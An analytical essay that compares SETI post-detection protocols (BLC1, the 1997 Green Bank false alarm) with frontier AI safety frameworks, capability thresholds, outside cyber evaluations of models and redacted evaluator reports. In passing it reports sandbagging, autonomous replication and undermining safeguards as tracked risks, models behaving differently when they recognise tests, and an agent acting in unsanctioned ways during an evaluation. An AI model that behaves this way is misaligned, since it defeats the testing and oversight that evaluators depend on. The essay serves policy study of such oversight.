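People ultimately care about harm, and capability is only a stand-in for it. A risk threshold is more direct because it limits how likely and how severe the harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not increase, by more than a stated number of percentage points, the chance that cybercriminals cause a stated amount of damage. Other industries already have rules like this. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

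A risk threshold could capture things that a capability test leaves out, such as who has access to the model and how well the safeguards work. But nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably, and a company that has to stay below a risk threshold has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would exceed it, and mainly use those capability thresholds to make decisions. This seems better than choosing capability thresholds by intuition, but the thresholds would still depend on the same unreliable estimates. Google DeepMind's use of "expected harm" in a capability threshold raises the same difficulty, because applying it requires an estimate of risk.

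Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is much easier to measure. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) as posing systemic risk, and puts stricter requirements on their developers. A developer can know roughly where a model will fall before training it. But compute is a poor guide to danger, and a fixed threshold becomes a worse one as training gets more efficient. If developers tripled training efficiency every year, as in Anthropic's example, then after two years they could match a model at the EU threshold with about a ninth of the compute, which would put the new model well below the threshold. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination.

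An incident can also serve as a trigger. When OpenAI explained its new approach to pacing development in August 2026, it cited the early evidence about Astra and an incident at Hugging Face that did not involve Astra. An incident shows what AI systems do in practice, including things that nobody predicted or thought to test. But somebody has to notice it, and by then the harm has begun. Stelling and colleagues note that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave little opportunity to learn from them. An incident trigger is therefore a sensible backstop, but a company that relied on it alone would respond to a danger only after the first accident.

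### Dangers that nobody listed

These companies all depend heavily on lists of abilities, and the lists differ. Google DeepMind has a category for harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework and deals with it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Anthropic's July 2026 table has no row for cyberattack, the ability that led OpenAI to pause some work on Astra. A sudden jump in one of these abilities would cross a threshold at one company and might cross none at another, even if the two models were equally dangerous.

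Dangers that nobody has listed are harder to prepare for. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The scores cover what companies had written down, so some may have been doing more in practice. Anthropic has also since replaced its policy. Still, outsiders can't tell whether a company is looking for new dangers if it hasn't published a process for finding them.

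OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a partial remedy, a second list of dangers that the company does not yet understand well. The list includes sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), autonomous replication and undermining safeguards. OpenAI said it was developing threat models and tests for them. A list like this lets a company track a suspected danger before anyone can define a threshold for it, but someone still has to suspect the danger first.

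A general clause would go further by covering any ability that could cause severe harm, listed or not. Astronomers already have something similar, because the First Protocol now covers technosignatures of every kind. It can be this broad because astronomers care about what caused the evidence, whatever its form. OpenAI's definition of Critical includes unprecedented threats, but only within the three areas the company tracks.

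Anthropic comes closer, because it treats its listed threats as the minimum that its regular risk reports must cover and has to explain how it decides which catastrophic risks to assess. A new danger can therefore enter a report without a change to the policy, but the company would have no response to it worked out in advance. Since nobody can describe an unknown danger beforehand, a general clause would probably be stronger if it set out a procedure, for instance by naming the people who can demand a review and specifying what must wait until the review ends.

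### Dangers that arrive between tests

Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months. Models could improve a lot in that time, so the policy also requires some updates between reports. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

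The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, not when the model gains the ability, so late testing delays the deadline. The rule for models in internal use also leaves out chemical and biological weapons. That is reasonable if the main worry is misuse by the public, but less so if an employee might misuse the model or someone might steal it.

Another weakness of fixed intervals is that they don't adjust to the pace of AI progress. If progress doubled in speed, a scenario Anthropic's own threshold describes, six months between reports would cover as much progress as a year did before, so the schedule would be least adequate when it mattered most. Testing after a set amount of progress would solve this in principle, but the company would need a reliable way to measure progress. A model can also become more dangerous after its last test without further training because, as Stelling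 and colleagues point out, people may build better tools around it or find new methods of attack.

For this reason, they argue that thresholds should include safety margins, so that a company acts while a model is still somewhat below the dangerous level and has time to prepare. The margin has to be larger than the improvement that could happen before the next test, so companies that rarely test their models need a wide margin. OpenAI in effect applied a margin to Astra by acting as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level. A wide margin also causes more false alarms, each of which may hold up useful work.

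The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to define measurable levels for each risk they identify, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. That provision does not specify how far ahead this level must be, so a company could comply by choosing one that the next model will pass.

### Whether a threshold can be precise

Many thresholds are vague because a company that writes a precise one has to guess which measurement will matter for models that do not exist yet. It might choose a test score that turns out to have little to do with real attacks, and then have to treat a harmless model as dangerous or a dangerous one as harmless. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds by saying that they "offer important flexibility" while the understanding of these risks is still developing. xAI and Magic, two other AI developers, rely heavily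 on numerical benchmarks instead.

But flexibility benefits whoever interprets the words, usually the company. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and that thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. If a model is nearly ready and a rival is about to release its own, people inside the company will be under pressure to choose the convenient reading of "significantly", and may not notice that they are doing so.

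Forgan and colleagues had a similar problem with the Rio Scale, because no set of questions could eliminate the scorer's judgement. They recommended scoring a signal immediately, scoring it again as data arrive, and having experts outside the team score it independently. They also recommended that the team publish its answer to each question as well as the total score. AI companies could do much the same when a threshold is vague. The threshold would remain vague, but outsiders could see where the evaluators disagreed, and a company would find it harder to quietly choose the reading that suited it.

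A company can also use different kinds of trigger for different responses. A mistaken numerical trigger does little damage if it only requires another week of testing or a call to an outside evaluator, but it does much more if it halts a training run. So it makes sense to use precise, sensitive triggers for minor responses and leave more room for judgement about disruptive ones, provided that someone other than the product team does the judging. Anthropic suggests something close to this for automated research, saying that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds could bring in less demanding safeguards. The July 2026 policy does not yet include any such thresholds.

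## Confirming the finding before acting on it

Once a result meets the trigger, somebody has to find out whether it is real. Astronomers have had plenty of practice, because their telescopes constantly pick up signals from human technology. AI developers have an extra difficulty, because a model can fail a capability test and still be dangerous.

### How astronomers explained BLC1

In April and May 2019, astronomers pointed the Parkes radio telescope in Australia at Proxima Centauri, the star nearest to the Sun, to study its flares. Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded SETI project, searched the same observations for signs of alien transmitters. Its software picked out 4,172,702 narrow-band signals (Smith, Price and colleagues, 2021, *A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest*).

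The telescope had alternated between the star (on-source) and other objects (off-source), so the team could sort through the signals by comparing the two sets of observations. A signal from near the star should disappear when the telescope turns away, whereas interference from local electronics usually shows up whichever way the telescope points. Only 5,160 of the signals appeared in more than one on-source observation and in none of the off-source ones. After closer inspection the team had one left, which became known as BLC1 ("Breakthrough Listen Candidate 1"). The telescope had recorded it on April 29, 2019, but the team did not find it until 2020.

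BLC1 appeared in five half-hour observations over about five hours. Its frequency drifted slowly, as astronomers would expect from a transmitter on a rotating or orbiting planet. But the on-source/off-source test was weaker than usual, because the astronomers had designed the observations to study flares. They had spent 30 minutes at a time on the star and only five on each comparison object, and the comparison objects gave off radio noise of their own. Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* that the same signal would have stood out only about a third as clearly in the off-source observations, but they thought they would still have seen it.

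They then looked for an ordinary explanation. The telescope had been working normally, and Australia had no registered transmitter at that frequency. A car or plane moving fast enough to cause the drift would have been out of range too soon. No known satellite or space probe matched the signal. The team observed the star again on three days in November 2020, and then for 12 hours a day over five days in 2021, repeating the original schedule at the same local time. They did not detect the signal again, which counted against BLC1 being alien but could not rule out a transmitter that had since stopped transmitting.

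BLC1 shows the risk of applying the First Protocol's "most plausible explanation" standard by elimination. The team had ruled out every human source they could list, but their list did not include the real cause.

They found it by searching for similar signals at other frequencies. Of 111 signals that had drifted in proportion to BLC1 at the same time, 36 looked strikingly like it, and another 27 signals were mirror images that drifted the other way. All of these lookalikes also appeared in off-source observations, so they had to be interference. BLC1 differed in frequency from three of them by multiples of about 2 MHz, a typical frequency for the clock oscillators in digital electronics. Sheikh and colleagues concluded that signals from human devices had mixed to produce new ones at other frequencies. BLC1 was one of these, and its strength happened to rise and fall in step with the telescope's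 schedule. They never identified the devices.

The decisive evidence came from signals that the software had rejected, which is a good reason to keep more than the promising part of the data. The search also produced more than four million signals, so even a filter that wrongly passed only one in a million would let through about four. Smith and colleagues therefore thought that any signal that survived their filters was probably a rare case of human interference.

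The team published its explanation in October 2021, two and a half years after the observation. Sheikh and colleagues turned their work into a ten-step checklist that ends with observing the target again, using both the same instrument and different ones. They also recommended observing from two sites at once where possible. The MeerKAT telescope in South Africa and the Parkes telescope can both see Proxima Centauri for about four and a half hours at a time, and interference near one would probably not reach the other.

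### When nobody else can check

A second telescope can help confirm a signal only if its astronomers hear about it in time. On May 15, 2015, a team using the RATAN-600 radio telescope in southern Russia recorded a strong signal from the direction of HD 164595, a star about 94 light-years away. The first public report came more than 15 months later, in a post on the space blog Centauri Dreams, *An Interesting SETI Candidate in Hercules* (2016). The SETI Institute (2016) noted that the Russian team had apparently seen the signal only once in 39 tries, and that by "both practice and protocol" they should have asked others early on to try to confirm it.

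Science News' *Radio signal probably not from extraterrestrials* reported that other astronomers looked for the signal once they knew about it and found nothing. The Russian observatory said the signal most probably came from Earth, in a statement quoted in Scroll.in's *The signal Russian astronomers thought was from a distant star*. That is very likely right, but failing to find a signal 15 months later is weak evidence about a burst that may have been brief.

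In the Russian team's defence, Air & Space's *So You've Heard a Potential Alien Signal* pointed out that the astronomers never claimed to have found aliens. A team that suspects a signal is interference may see no reason to bother its colleagues. This suggests that a team should need much less evidence to ask another observatory to check a signal than to announce anything.

In October 1998, someone broke into the SETI League's private email list for checking signals and claimed to have detected one from EQ Pegasi, a nearby pair of stars. He said he had used his employer's ten-metre satellite dish after hours and would lose his job if he gave his name, so nobody could question him. He then went to the BBC, which ran the story. According to the SETI League's *Apparent Hoax Dismays SETI Scientists* (1998), none of its 63 active stations around the world could confirm the signal.

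The SETI League's director later revealed in *Anatomy of a SETI Hoax* (Shuch, 1999) that the hoaxer had made the images with a graphics program. An astronomer at Boston University had rejected the data within minutes, according to Space Daily's *SETI Hacked By Prankster* (1998), but League members spent three weeks testing the claim. Tabloids then suggested that the astronomers were helping to cover up a discovery. The League afterwards restricted its list to registered stations, which kept out pranksters but would also keep out a genuine discoverer with no connection to the League.

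The First Protocol gives astronomers reasons to share a signal early, and any observatory with the right equipment can point a telescope at the same star. An outside evaluator, however, can test an unreleased AI model only if the company grants access.

### Why a failed test proves little

A test's result depends on elicitation and on how long and how often the model gets to try. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Breaking into it takes 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

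If three in ten was the model's true success rate, a tester who ran the simulation once would have had a 70% chance of seeing it fail. With ten runs, the chance of seeing only failures would have been 0.7^10, or about 3%. But if the model succeeded only one time in ten, that chance would be about 35%. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so even a low success rate may be dangerous.

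Repeating a test corrects for bad luck but not for poor elicitation, which affects every run. The Decoder reported that the AI Security Institute acknowledged it may have slightly underestimated openly available models because it had not tuned them for its tests. A result can also go out of date while a developer is still improving a model. The institute later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks at the time. Models also often recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

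A failed test shows only that one version of a model did not succeed with particular tools in a limited number of tries. A success is stronger evidence, because a model cannot easily break into a network by luck. A success can still mislead if the model has seen the answer before, or if the test was easier than its designers intended.

Running more tests may also be dangerous. An astronomer can look at a star again without affecting anything, but a tester has to let the model attack something, and in the Hugging Face incident the attack spread beyond the test. The AI Security Institute has reported that an agent behaved in unsanctioned ways during one of the institute's routine cyber evaluations, and in October 2026 it described new security measures for its tests. A company that suspects a model is dangerous should therefore secure its test environment before running more tests.

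### An outside test of the Astra models

In November 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same Critical rating for cybersecurity as GPT-6 Astra. On December 1, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provided evidence from outside OpenAI. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it and, unlike in earlier tests, did not plant a route for the models to find.

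| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Did not succeed | Did not succeed |

These times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its simulations before.

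The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating. Those results mainly concern the part of the Critical definition about new kinds of attack on hardened targets. On the other part, about unknown flaws in many real systems, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported more mixed results. Irregular, the security company that published it, tested models on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the "Elite" category.

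Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that limit what the institute's result can show:

- No security team was watching the network, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped notice.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold.
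- The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users.
- OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off.

The setup error is the most serious of these for anyone who wants to know whether the models could break in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. Switching the safeguards off was reasonable because the aim was to measure what the models could do, and safeguards don't always work. When OpenAI tried to trick GPT-6 Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That still left some requests for the company's other protections to catch.

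Some of the limits could also have made the models look less capable than they are. The models had no internet access, and the institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling". GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts, so its failures do not show that it lacks the ability.

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, but it published these results 89 days after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. A hold that depended on published outside confirmation would have lasted those 89 days. The institute was also confirming a rating that OpenAI had already given its own models, somewhat to OpenAI's disadvantage. Outside evaluators matter more when a company says that a model has not crossed a threshold, because the company then has an interest in the answer. Their evidence is also weakest in that case, because they would be relying on the model's failures.

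### When a hold should start

Whether to act at once or wait for confirmation depends on how likely the danger is and how much harm would come from acting on a false alarm or waiting when the danger is real. An example with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose 5% of new models have some dangerous ability. A test detects it in 80% of the models that have it, and wrongly reports it in 10% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and 40 of them test positive. So do 95 of the 950 harmless models. A model that tests positive therefore has a 40 in 135 chance of being dangerous, or about 30%.

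If a second, independent test with the same error rates is also positive, 32 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones remain on average, and the chance that a flagged model is dangerous rises to about 77%. A second positive would add much less evidence if both tests used a network with the same setup error. BLC1 had the same weakness, because its five appearances all came from one telescope following one schedule.

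Now suppose that the delay from a hold does 1 unit of harm, whether or not the model is dangerous, and that going ahead with a dangerous model does 20. If the hold prevents that larger harm, it is worth imposing whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 20, or 5%.

| Test results so far | Chance that the model is dangerous | Expected harm without a hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1.0 |
| One negative | 1.2% | 0.2 |
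| One positive | 30% | 5.9 |
| One positive, then one negative | 8.6% | 1.7 |
| Two positives | 77% | 15.4 |

After one positive test, the expected harm is almost six times the cost of a hold. The company should therefore stop first and confirm afterwards, even though the model is still more likely to be harmless than dangerous. The company should not resume work after a single negative retest, because the chance that the model is dangerous would still be 8.6%. A second negative retest would lower that chance to about 2%.

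The answer depends heavily on how much worse the harm would be than the hold. If the harm were three times as bad, the company would need a 33% chance of danger to justify stopping, and one positive test would fall just short. Much of the disagreement about precautionary holds is probably about this ratio, and about whether a hold at one company prevents the harm or only leaves a competitor to cause it.

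Astronomers can delay an announcement with little risk, because a distant transmitter does not become more dangerous while they check it and they can keep observing in the meantime. The BLC1 team could spend months on its analysis without harming anyone. But a dangerous AI model may already be in use inside the company that developed it, where it could damage other systems, and someone could steal its weights before the tests are finished. OpenAI paused its riskier work on Astra before the finding was confirmed, much as Anthropic had applied stronger safeguards to a model as a precaution in May 2025.

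### The case against acting early

The main objection is that people may stop trusting a protocol that keeps raising false alarms. In the example, 95 of the 135 models that test positive are harmless, so about 70% of the holds would be unnecessary. Staff who had been through several unnecessary holds might treat the next one as a formality. Managers might quietly raise the threshold or demand more proof, and they could cite the past false alarms to justify it.

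Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute has had his own false alarms, including a 1997 signal that came from a solar research satellite, as Smithsonian reported. In Astronomy's *The ‘promising’ SETI signal probably isn’t aliens*, he described the temptation to dismiss each new candidate, but said, "With that kind of attitude you'll never find anything." The habit is hard to break because people who dismiss any given signal will almost always be right.

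The loss of trust matters, and the 1 unit in the example leaves it out. But after one positive test, the expected harm is 5.9, so the damage to trust from each hold would have to be nearly five times as bad as the delay itself before waiting became the better choice. That could happen if every alarm stopped a whole company for months. It seems much less likely if the first alarm stops only the riskiest uses of a model for a few days while testers repeat the test.

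Quick retests would also clear most of the false alarms. With the same error rates, about 77 of the 95 harmless models would pass two further tests and go back to normal use, but so would one or two of the 40 dangerous ones. The company would have to schedule those tests in advance and have people ready to run them, because otherwise a short hold easily becomes a long one.

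## Who is told, in what order, and what leaks

The First Protocol assumes that news of a detection will spread in stages. In *Media Reaction to a SETI Success*, Shostak (1997) reduced these to four: astronomers confirm the signal, if possible with help from a distant observatory, then tell other astronomers, then governments, and finally the public. He called the plan "reasonable and laudable" but predicted that it would fail because the public would hear about the signal before anyone had finished confirming it. He had seen how easily that could happen a few months earlier.

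### The false alarm of June 1997

The SETI Institute's Project Phoenix had been using the 140-foot telescope at Green Bank, West Virginia, for only a few weeks when it picked up a promising narrow-band signal. Jill Tarter was at the controls. For hours, the signal vanished whenever the telescope turned away from the target star and returned when it turned back.

The team would normally have checked the signal with a second antenna in Woodbury, Georgia, but it had been out of action for a few days. The star was also about to set and would be out of view for 12 hours. In Air & Space magazine's *Aliens on Line 1*, Shostak recalled that the team thought about asking a telescope in Europe or Australia to take over, but didn't feel confident enough to call. Some of them read the First Protocol while they waited, but they were already following its instruction to check the signal carefully.

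About half a day into the alarm, Bill Broad of the New York Times phoned Shostak to ask about "that interesting signal you're following". Shostak suspected that the news had got out through an innocent phone conversation between Institute staff and someone outside. Nobody from the government had called. Within six hours he told Broad that the team suspected a satellite, and they confirmed this soon afterwards. (His later magazine article has three hours, but the 1997 paper is probably more reliable because he wrote it the same year.)

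The signal came from SOHO, a solar observatory with a 10-watt transmitter about a million miles from Earth. Radio telescopes pick up some energy from outside their main beam, in directions called sidelobes, and SOHO happened to be where its signal would look like one from the star.

The New York Times did not run a story on the false alarm, but it might well have if the team had needed several days to trace the signal to the satellite. Shostak was not willing to lie to a reporter or refuse to talk, so he would have said that the signal showed signs of being extraterrestrial and that he was asking another observatory to check it. He thought even a responsible newspaper would have printed that.

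### The Martian meteorite

Shostak based his expectation of what would happen next on the news of possible microfossils in a Martian meteorite. NASA planned to announce the finding at a press conference in August 1996, but the story leaked and the New York Times printed it. The day before the press conference, Richard Berendzen discussed life on Mars on national television and Shostak talked to CNN, though neither had worked on the meteorite. The scientists who had were keeping quiet because of NASA's embargo, so people who knew less about the evidence were the first to explain it.

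The New York Times covered the meteorite every day for a week and then almost dropped the subject. By the third day it was running personality stories about the scientists. If a detection followed the same pattern, most people would pay attention for about a week, but the BLC1 team needed months to explain its signal.

Shostak concluded that there will be no secrecy without a policy of secrecy, and that the story will leak before astronomers have finished confirming the signal. The second conclusion is a little too strong, because people have little reason to talk about a signal that excites nobody. BLC1 did reach the press before its discoverers had published anything, but the public heard nothing about the Russian signal from HD 164595 for more than 15 months.

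He advised routing all inquiries to one person and keeping every SETI group up to date, because reporters would call every group. He also warned against stalling, since other people would then take over the story. The 2026 text fits this advice better than the 1989 text because it lets scientists talk about a signal while they are still checking it.

### Would governments keep a detection secret?

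Ken Wisian, a geophysicist and retired US Air Force major general, worried that one country might try to keep an alien message to itself. In *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik*, Wisian (2020) summarized a paper he had written with John Traphagan. They argued that a message might contain revolutionary technology, and that a country with sole access to it might come to dominate the others. Communicating with another star requires a large, specialized facility, and Wisian supposed that the world has about a dozen, far fewer than the number of targets the United States and its allies had picked out in Iraq. A superpower might therefore think it could keep its own access while denying it to everyone else, and the struggle could end in a war between superpowers. Wisian and Traphagan doubted that governments in this position would care about a protocol written by scientists.

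Wisian wanted binding treaties, which he admitted were unlikely, and observatories run jointly by several countries, with a flow of data that no partner could interrupt. The original paper also recommended securing SETI facilities like nuclear power plants.

Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, replied that a monopoly was very unlikely to work. Search telescopes are expensive because they must cover a wide range of frequencies and many parts of the sky. Once astronomers know a signal's position and frequency, a much simpler receiver will usually do. Many countries could adapt one or more ordinary satellite dishes for tens of thousands to millions of dollars. They would also have plenty of time, because even the nearest star is four light-years away and an answer to any question would take at least eight years.

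They also doubted that a message would be useful so quickly. Medieval scholars could not have used a textbook on nuclear weapons, because they lacked the necessary physics and engineering. A government that hid a detection would also give up the prestige of perhaps the greatest discovery of the modern era.

But Wright and colleagues conceded that a government might wrongly believe it had a monopoly and act on that belief. They feared that heavy security would encourage this mistake, so they recommended sharing data and educating policymakers instead. Education may not work fast enough in a crisis. Sharing data seems the stronger remedy, because a cheap dish is useful only to people who know where to point it. Once observatories in several countries have the coordinates, a government has little left to seize.

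John Gertz, a former chair of the SETI Institute's board, saw no good reason to hide a detection, but he wanted to keep the coordinates of the signal's source secret (Gertz, 2016, *Post-Detection SETI Protocols & METI*). He worried that anyone with the coordinates and a transmitter could reply before humankind had decided whether to. He suggested giving the data to a committee that reported to the UN Security Council. Linguists could study the message without learning where it came from, and only a few approved astronomers would get the coordinates. He thought criminal penalties might help enforce these restrictions.

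Gertz conceded that hiding the coordinates would be difficult, at least in Western democracies, because many telescopes would and should help confirm the signal. If the plan worked anyway, a few officials would have the kind of monopoly that worried Wisian. Openness also carries a serious risk, because anyone could send a message that nobody could recall. But a struggle over secret coordinates could start within days, years before a reply to any message could arrive.

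### Who should hear about a dangerous model

Gertz's distinction between the fact of a discovery and its details is also useful for AI. OpenAI told the public about Astra the day after concluding it could not rule out the Critical level, and before it had finished testing. This reversed the astronomers' order, which is to confirm first. Such an early announcement does little harm, because an attacker who learns that a model may be able to break into well-protected systems still doesn't know how to do it.

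The details are more dangerous, and different people need different details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private: it could help malicious actors, or it is commercially sensitive, like details of training and computing power.

| Detail | Who needs it | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| That a model may have crossed a threshold, and in what field | Anyone who might have to prepare | Few people, though rivals learn that the ability is within reach |
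| Software flaws that the model found | The people who maintain the software | Attackers, until users install a fix |
| Prompts and tools that brought out the ability | Evaluators who want to repeat the test | People with access to a similar model |
| How the company monitors its models | Rivals who want to improve their own monitoring | People who want to evade it |
| Training methods and computing power | Evaluators who are forecasting the next model | Rivals who want to catch up |

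People who maintain vulnerable software need the most specific information, and they need it before the public gets it. They can also use a powerful model to find flaws themselves, which is why Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. The main difficulty is that a company can warn a few hundred organizations privately, but it can't warn everyone who runs a server without also informing attackers.

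Government evaluators can receive more details than the public can. In a written answer of December 3, published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a British minister said that the AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment. But a company may use a model for its own research long before deploying it. A government that hears about the model just before release may then have missed the period when a theft or an accident inside the company was most likely.

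Rival companies are the hardest group to deal with. An astronomer should first call other astronomers, who can check the signal and have little reason to keep it from anyone else. An AI company's peers, by contrast, are its competitors. Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that they need to know one another's safety methods in enough detail to copy them and find out whether they work. Cotra said that social and legal obstacles make it very hard to share such details privately, and companies that have tried have found it very difficult.

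They therefore learn about one another's work mainly from what they publish. Cotra often talks to company researchers who read rivals' risk reports for practical help with training or monitoring but usually find too little detail. So a company that leaves a safety method out of a public report to keep it from attackers also keeps it from competitors who could use it to make their own models safer.

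### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most informative test of these choices so far concerns AI research itself. On November 5, 2026, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

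METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. These numbers matter because Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the rate of progress.

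Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The report opens with that disclosure. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the material was confidential and could have helped other developers move faster.

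This is a real safety argument, since publishing a faster way to build powerful models could speed up every developer. A company would also want to keep such a method secret for commercial reasons. Outsiders can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction, and Anthropic's own staff may not always know either.

### What a redacted report can establish

Readers can still check the remaining evidence. The main public measurement is an index of model capabilities that Anthropic adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. A cautious reader could accept from these figures that progress had sped up but doubt that it had doubled.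 Anyone more confident that it had doubled is relying partly on METR's judgement of evidence that Anthropic removed.

Readers have also had to guess what the missing evidence would add. Cotra, who had neither worked on the assessment nor seen the unredacted version, judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already. That same week, the company told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than it was allowed to print. He may be right, but METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers shouldn't assume that it all points the same way.

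An earlier document shows how much a public version can leave out without being false. In its public August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said it was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

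The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess, but left out how close that guess was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. The public learned of METR's assessment about three months after the original report.

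A reviewer can correct the public record in this way only if it has seen what is missing, and readers need to know exactly what the reviewer has checked. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts to compare. METR (2026) also discussed the redactions in the public version of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 when it reviewed that report. But Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. Someone who knew only that METR had reviewed all three reports could easily assume that it had vouched for the same things each time.

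The most useful assurance would be that nothing in the omitted evidence seriously undermines the published conclusion. In November METR instead provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least shows readers what was left out.

Readers also have to trust the reviewer. Cotra pointed out that if evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell whether they did a good job, and companies can get away with choosing friendly ones. A second group could examine the same private evidence without seeing the first group's conclusions. This would help if the groups agreed, and perhaps even more if they disagreed. But every new reviewer is another possible source of leaks. METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, trying but failing to reach internal data. METR believed they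 had obtained nothing sensitive.

Members of the British Parliament have also asked to see the evidence. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Byrne replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026).

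Byrne has the stronger argument. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish the evidence, but sharing it with a committee that kept it confidential would not speed up any rival. If Anthropic is worried about leaks from Parliament, as it reasonably could be, it could let members read the report in a secure room without giving them a copy.

### Employees as a channel

All these arrangements depend on the company admitting it has found something. If it doesn't, its employees may be the only people who can tell anyone.

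Shostak's rule about secrecy is less reliable for AI companies. The SETI Institute had no policy of secrecy, and a casual conversation was enough to alert a newspaper. AI companies do have such policies, and their staff usually sign confidentiality agreements. Many staff also own shares that could lose value if a dangerous finding delayed a release. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies to let staff report risks anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. Whistleblower laws now protect some of these disclosures.

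A leak to a journalist may force a silent company to answer, but it may also spread a false alarm. The employee may have seen only one test, and in the previous section's worked example, about 70% of the models that failed a first safety check were harmless. Broad, too, heard about the Green Bank signal while it still looked real. The employee may also pass on details that help attackers, because nobody has separated them from what is safe to share.

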